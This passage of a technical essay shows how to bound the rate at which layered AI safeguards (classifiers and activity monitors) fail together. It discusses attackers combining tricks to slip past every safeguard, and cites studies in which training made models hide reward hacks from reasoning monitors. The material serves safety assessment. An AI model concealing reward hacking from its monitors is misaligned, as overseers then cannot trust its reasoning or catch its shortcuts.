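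In the chatbot example, an attack gets past the stack only if all three safeguards miss it. If both classifiers use the same software to decode text and the monitor uses its own, two faults can make all three miss an attack, so the cut is 2. If all three apply the same written policy, one omission in the policy is enough, and the cut falls to 1.

He and Yu prove that a group of any size can have a cut of 1, and that adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can't increase the cut. Finding a new shared input can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged, so an incomplete map can make a group look safer than it is. They recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared.

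They also ran simulations in which a fault corrupted one source of evidence and two of three reviewers had to approve:

| Simulated reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% |

The simulated "models" differed only in their labels, and He and Yu programmed how often a fault would mislead a reviewer, so these figures are not evidence that changing models is useless. The simulations confirm that their software agrees with their formulas. They also wrote a benchmark of 120 tasks for real models but have not reported results from it.

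The map can't supply an alpha-factor because it doesn't show how often a fault occurs or how often it causes a miss. He and Yu state that the cut is not a probability of safety. A company with sparse data can use the map mainly to identify which pairs of safeguards should not be pooled with each other. Two classifiers with a common decoder belong in a different category from a classifier and a monitor that have nothing known in common.

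### Checking whether pooling is defensible

An analyst who has kept the full test results can use the single failures to check whether the safeguards are exchangeable. If they are, each single failure is equally likely to belong to any of them. A split of 0, 7 and 30 among 37 independent failures would then have a probability of less than one in a million. But the failures in the hazard-page study weren't independent, because the runs repeated a few pages. Counting substances instead of runs gives a split of 0, 1 and 3, and a split at least that uneven would occur a third of the time by chance. Such a test can rule out pooling, but passing it with only four failures doesn't justify pooling.

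The double failures need the same check. If there are six and all involve the same two of three safeguards, the probability of that pattern under exchangeability is 3/729, or 0.4%, and the analyst should not pool. With only three double failures, the probability is 11%, which is weak evidence against pooling.

Whatever these tests show, the analyst should calculate how much pooling changes the answer by comparing the pooled upper bound on the component share with the upper bound for each safeguard separately, using the same s. When failures fall evenly on the safeguards, the two calculations agree exactly, even if the data are sparse, so any gap comes from unevenness in the record.

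| Upper bound on the share of misses that another safeguard shares, s = 2 | 2,000-attack example | Three models, counting runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 25% | 14% |
| Safeguard with the fewest misses | 25% | 100% |
| Safeguard with the most misses | 25% | 6.3% |

The company can defend pooling if it would make the same decision using the highest of the separate bounds. It would in the 2,000-attack example, because all the bounds are the same. For the three models, a claim that relies on the 14% fails this check. Until the company has seen some GPT-5-mini failures, it should instead assume that all of them might be shared.

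## When past failures do not represent future ones

The bounds also depend on failure events being exchangeable, in addition to safeguards. This means that the probability of a sequence of events doesn't depend on their order, so twenty single failures followed by a joint one are as probable as the joint failure followed by the twenty single ones. Troffaes and colleagues update their priors on recorded failures and use the result to predict new ones. This makes sense only if the old and new failures come from the same source, which is often not the case for AI safeguards.

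### Attackers who combine weaknesses

Suppose a company's record contains an attack written in a cipher, which only the two classifiers missed, and an attack spread over several days, which only the activity monitor missed. If the next attacker uses both methods at once, all three safeguards may miss the attack. The record would contain no example of all three failing together, because nobody had yet combined the two methods.

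A joint-failure fraction estimated from ordinary use does not apply to attackers, who can deliberately cause joint failures that would hardly ever happen by chance. The method still works for failures that ordinary users cause. The company can keep one set of bounds for ordinary inputs and another for adversarial ones, then combine them.

The combined figure can be very different from the ordinary one. If attackers cause 20% of future failure events and 80% of those are joint, while 5% of the rest are joint, the overall joint-failure fraction is

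0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

A company that had studied only ordinary use would have reported 5%. Attackers could cause a fifth of the failure events while sending only 1% of all demands, if half of their demands defeated at least one safeguard, compared with 2% of ordinary demands.

Separate bounds also show where the company lacks data. With s = 2, twenty single failures from ordinary use give an upper bound of 9.1% for ordinary inputs. Without any adversarial tests, the bounds for attackers are 0 and 100%, and the overall upper bound is 0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 27%. Suppose the company then hires testers, who produce ten separate failure events, six of them joint. The adversarial bounds become 50% and 67%, and the overall bounds become 10% and 21%. These figures apply only if attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers.

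The rate of joint failures matters even against attackers, because it affects how many attempts they need. In the 2,000-attack example, all three safeguards missed 0.2% of attacks. Someone who sent similar attacks at random would have an 86% chance of getting at least one past all three within 1,000 attempts. Halving the joint miss rate would reduce this only to 63%, so the company also needs to limit the number of attempts, for example by closing accounts. Attackers who learn from each refusal will need fewer attempts than those who send attacks at random.

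Even unfamiliar prompts can make old results misleading. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten guardrail models tested were less accurate on 145 new, mostly adversarial prompts than on published ones. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B, but by only 6.5 percentage points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. If the miss rates of two independent safeguards both rose from 9% to 66%, their joint-failure fraction would rise from 5% to 49% by chance alone.

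### A different mix of inputs

Even without attacks or changes to the safeguards, the joint-failure fraction can also change if the mix of inputs changes, because some kinds of input cause more joint failures than others. Software engineers describe the mix expected in real use with an *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each kind of input.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* introduces HIP-LLM, a method that uses the operational profile to weight test results. It divides a model's tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and the domains into subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++. Results in one subdomain can inform the estimate for another in the same domain, but the method treats domains as independent. It then combines the subdomain estimates into domain estimates, and those into an overall estimate,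 using the weights from the profile. For users who mostly write code, coding results therefore count for more than legal ones, even if the benchmark has equal numbers of legal and coding questions.

A joint-failure fraction needs a slightly different weighting, because it is a share of failure events and some kinds of demand produce more of those than others. If kind i makes up a share w_i of demands, a fraction f_i of those demands produce a failure event, and a fraction J_i of those events are joint, the overall joint-failure fraction is

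J = Σ(w_i × f_i × J_i) / Σ(w_i × f_i)

Suppose 2% of English demands produce a failure event, and 5% of those events are joint. For Swahili, the figures are 10% and 60%.

| | Swahili share of demands | Joint-failure fraction | Demands with a joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50% | 51% | 3.1% |
| First month of use | 5% | 16% | 0.4% |
| After a launch in Kenya | 20% | 36% | 1.3% |

The launch in Kenya more than doubles the joint-failure fraction and triples the rate of joint failures. A company that has kept separate counts for each language can recalculate both without running any new tests. If it is unsure of the future share of Swahili, it can calculate the bounds for the lowest and highest plausible shares and report the whole range.

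Reweighting doesn't account for attackers, whose inputs depend on which safeguards the company uses. The HIP-LLM paper similarly separates reliability, which engineers can study under benign conditions, from security, which requires analyzing the attacker. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and is drawn independently from the operational profile. Agents that carry memory between tasks violate this assumption, and these are the agents an activity monitor has to watch.

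### Retraining and old counts

Old failure counts can also become obsolete when the monitored model changes. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. If training also rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself, the model may stop mentioning its shortcuts but keep taking them.

To measure this effect, Google studied a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If total hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.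 When Google hid the model's thoughts in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

The passage gives no results for monitors, but we can calculate the likely effect. Suppose two monitors read only the reasoning. Each misses every silent hack and 5% of the hacks that the model mentions, and their misses on the mentioned hacks are independent.

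| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hacks | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Hacks that both monitors miss | 11.4% | 36.6% |
| Joint-failure fraction | 58% | 86% |

A third monitor of the same kind would hardly help, because it would also miss every silent hack. A monitor that checks the model's actions or finished code might catch some of them. The two existing monitors did not change during the run, so a company that restarts its count only when it updates a safeguard would have kept using the old count.

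Other training choices can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models, some of which used a *KL penalty*, a common setting that discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour. Models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem.

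How to use the old counts after such a change is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose the company in the example recorded 100 failure events before the change, 58 of them joint, and 20 after it, 17 of them joint.

| Use of the old counts | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled with the new ones, s = 2 | 61% | 63% |
| As prior limits of 50% and 65%, s from 1 to 10 | 73% | 84% |
| Discarded, s = 2 | 77% | 86% |

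Pooling gives the narrowest bounds, but they are the least accurate because the true fraction is now 86%. The company should discard the old counts when a change affects something that several safeguards rely on, such as the monitored model's reasoning, a shared decoder or the written policy. For smaller changes, using the old counts as prior limits, with a range for s, is a reasonable compromise.

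If only one safeguard has changed, the company can often keep using the record by running the new version on the stored demands and replacing only that safeguard's results. This doesn't work if the developers trained the new version on its predecessor's recorded misses. The new version would then do well on the stored demands without necessarily doing better on new ones, and the estimated joint-failure fraction would be too low.

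### When the record may be wrong

Some events may be recorded in the wrong category, even after the company has settled its coding rules for ambiguous events. Under near-ignorance, even a tiny chance of such an error can leave the bounds at 0 and 100%. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves this and sets out the conditions under which it happens. The paper distinguishes an event's true category from its recorded one and assumes that the analyst knows the probability of each recorded category given each true one. The *likelihood* is the probability of the whole record given the fraction of events that truly belong to each category.

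The theorem concerns any bounded, continuous function of those fractions, such as the joint-failure fraction. Its upper expectation stays at the highest possible value, whatever the data, if

- the upper expectation over the set of priors was already at that value before the data
- the likelihood is greater than zero at every point where the function reaches that value
- the likelihood is continuous in a small neighbourhood of those points.

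The same holds for the lower expectation and the lowest possible value. If the likelihood is continuous and greater than zero everywhere, neither bound ever changes.

If every failure is joint, the joint-failure fraction is 100%. If the company also files 1% of joint failures as single, the probability of getting twenty records of single failures is 0.01 to the power of 20, or one in 10^40. Because this probability is greater than zero, the upper bound on the fraction stays at 100%. With perfect records, the probability is exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't apply and the bound falls to 9.1%.

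Piatti and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient conditions for the bounds in Walley's model to be informative. The upper bound on a category falls below 100% only if the record contains at least one entry that an event in that category could never have produced. The lower bound rises above zero only if at least one entry could have come from no other category. Recording errors that go in only one direction therefore make only one bound uninformative. A company that sometimes files joint failures as single ones, but never the reverse, can still get a useful lower bound from a recorded joint failure.

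The result depends on priors extremely close to certainty. With a 1% error rate, twenty records of single failures will overwhelm every prior except those that expect fewer than about one failure event in 5 × 10^37 to be single. Piatti and colleagues suggest excluding priors too close to certainty, and report that learning was possible in preliminary experiments when they did so. The table shows the effect of limiting the prior value of the joint-failure fraction, again for twenty failures all recorded as single. It assumes that s = 2 and that the company never records a single failure as joint.

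| Joint failures filed as single | Upper bound under near-ignorance | Prior value at most 99.99% | Prior value at most 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 44% | 20% |

Piatti and colleagues think the main difficulty is justifying the choice of limit. This choice seems to matter little when errors are uncommon, since both limits in the table give almost the same bound. When the company misfiles half of its joint failures, one limit gives a bound more than twice as high as the other, and the company would do better to improve its records.

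Another way out is to verify a single failure so thoroughly that its record cannot be wrong. If the other nineteen records have a 1% error rate, this lowers the near-ignorance upper bound from 100% to 9.2%. But Piatti and colleagues argue that there may always be some chance of error, in which case treating the record as certain is an assumption much like the limit on the priors.

Correcting the bounds for recording errors afterwards doesn't work. Suppose the company files 5% of single failures as joint and 10% of joint failures as single. An analyst might apply Walley's formula to the twenty records, get a lower bound of zero for the recorded joint share, and then adjust it for these error rates. The adjusted bound is (0 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10), or −5.9%, which is impossible because a share can't be negative. Most people who use Walley's model treat their records as perfect. Piatti and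 colleagues say this is hard to justify in theory but has given useful results in practice, and they leave the contradiction unresolved.

### Safeguards tested separately

A record can also be accurate but incomplete, for example when one vendor tests the input classifier and another tests the output classifier on different attacks. Troffaes and Coolen (2009) extended Walley's model to such records. They studied a system of two components, A and B, that fails only when both fail. Some tests cover only A, some cover only B, and some show only whether the whole system failed.

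Let N_A, N_B and N_C be the numbers of these tests and n_A, n_B and n_C the numbers of failures. Without any assumption about how A and B depend on each other, the probability that both fail next time lies between

n_C / (N + s) and (n_A + n_B + n_C + s) / (N + s)

where N is the total number of tests. At the lower limit, no failure seen in a separate test coincided with a failure of the other component. At the upper limit, every one did.

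Suppose each classifier misses 10% of the attacks in its own test, and no one has tested them together.

| Attacks on each classifier | Both miss, assuming independence | Both miss, no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00% to 1.04% | 0% to 10.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.00% to 1.00% | 0% to 10.0% |

A hundred times as much data hardly narrows the second range, because testing the safeguards separately never shows whether they fail together. Troffaes and Coolen warn that wrongly assuming independence can make the estimate too precise and understate the risk.

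Their range also allows for *selection bias*, where the choice of what to test or report depends on the results. For example, someone might test A only when B has worked, or report every double failure as a failure of B. Because the range allows for this, adding data can widen the bounds. If both classifiers miss the same 5 of 200 attacks in a joint test, that test alone gives bounds of 2.5% and 3.5%. Adding the two separate tests of 1,000 attacks widens them to 0.2% and 9.4%. An analyst who trusts how the joint tests were selected should calculate the bounds from those tests alone.

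### Warning signs and responses

| Problem | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Users rephrase a request slightly after each refusal; different tricks defeat different safeguards | Test the tricks in combination; keep a separate adversarial count, with an upper bound of 100% until there are results |
| Changing inputs | A language, topic or length of session becomes more common than the weights allow for | Reweight the counts; test any kind of input that has none |
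| Retraining | A new version of a safeguard or of the model it watches, or a new training setting | Rerun the stored demands; start a new count if the change affects several safeguards |
| Misfiled events | Two reviewers put the same failure in different categories | Recheck a sample of single and joint failures; exclude extreme priors |
| Separate tests | The safeguards' records list different demands | Run the safeguards together; until then, make no assumption about overlap |

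The order of events can reveal changes that nobody noticed. If 4 of 40 failure events are joint and all 4 are among the last ten, that pattern would have a probability of 0.2% if the events were exchangeable, so something has probably changed. With only 2 joint failures, both among the last ten, the probability is 6%, which is much weaker evidence. A company that has seen very few joint failures therefore can't rely on its record to reveal a change, and should reconsider its old counts whenever it knows that the safeguards, the model or the users have changed.
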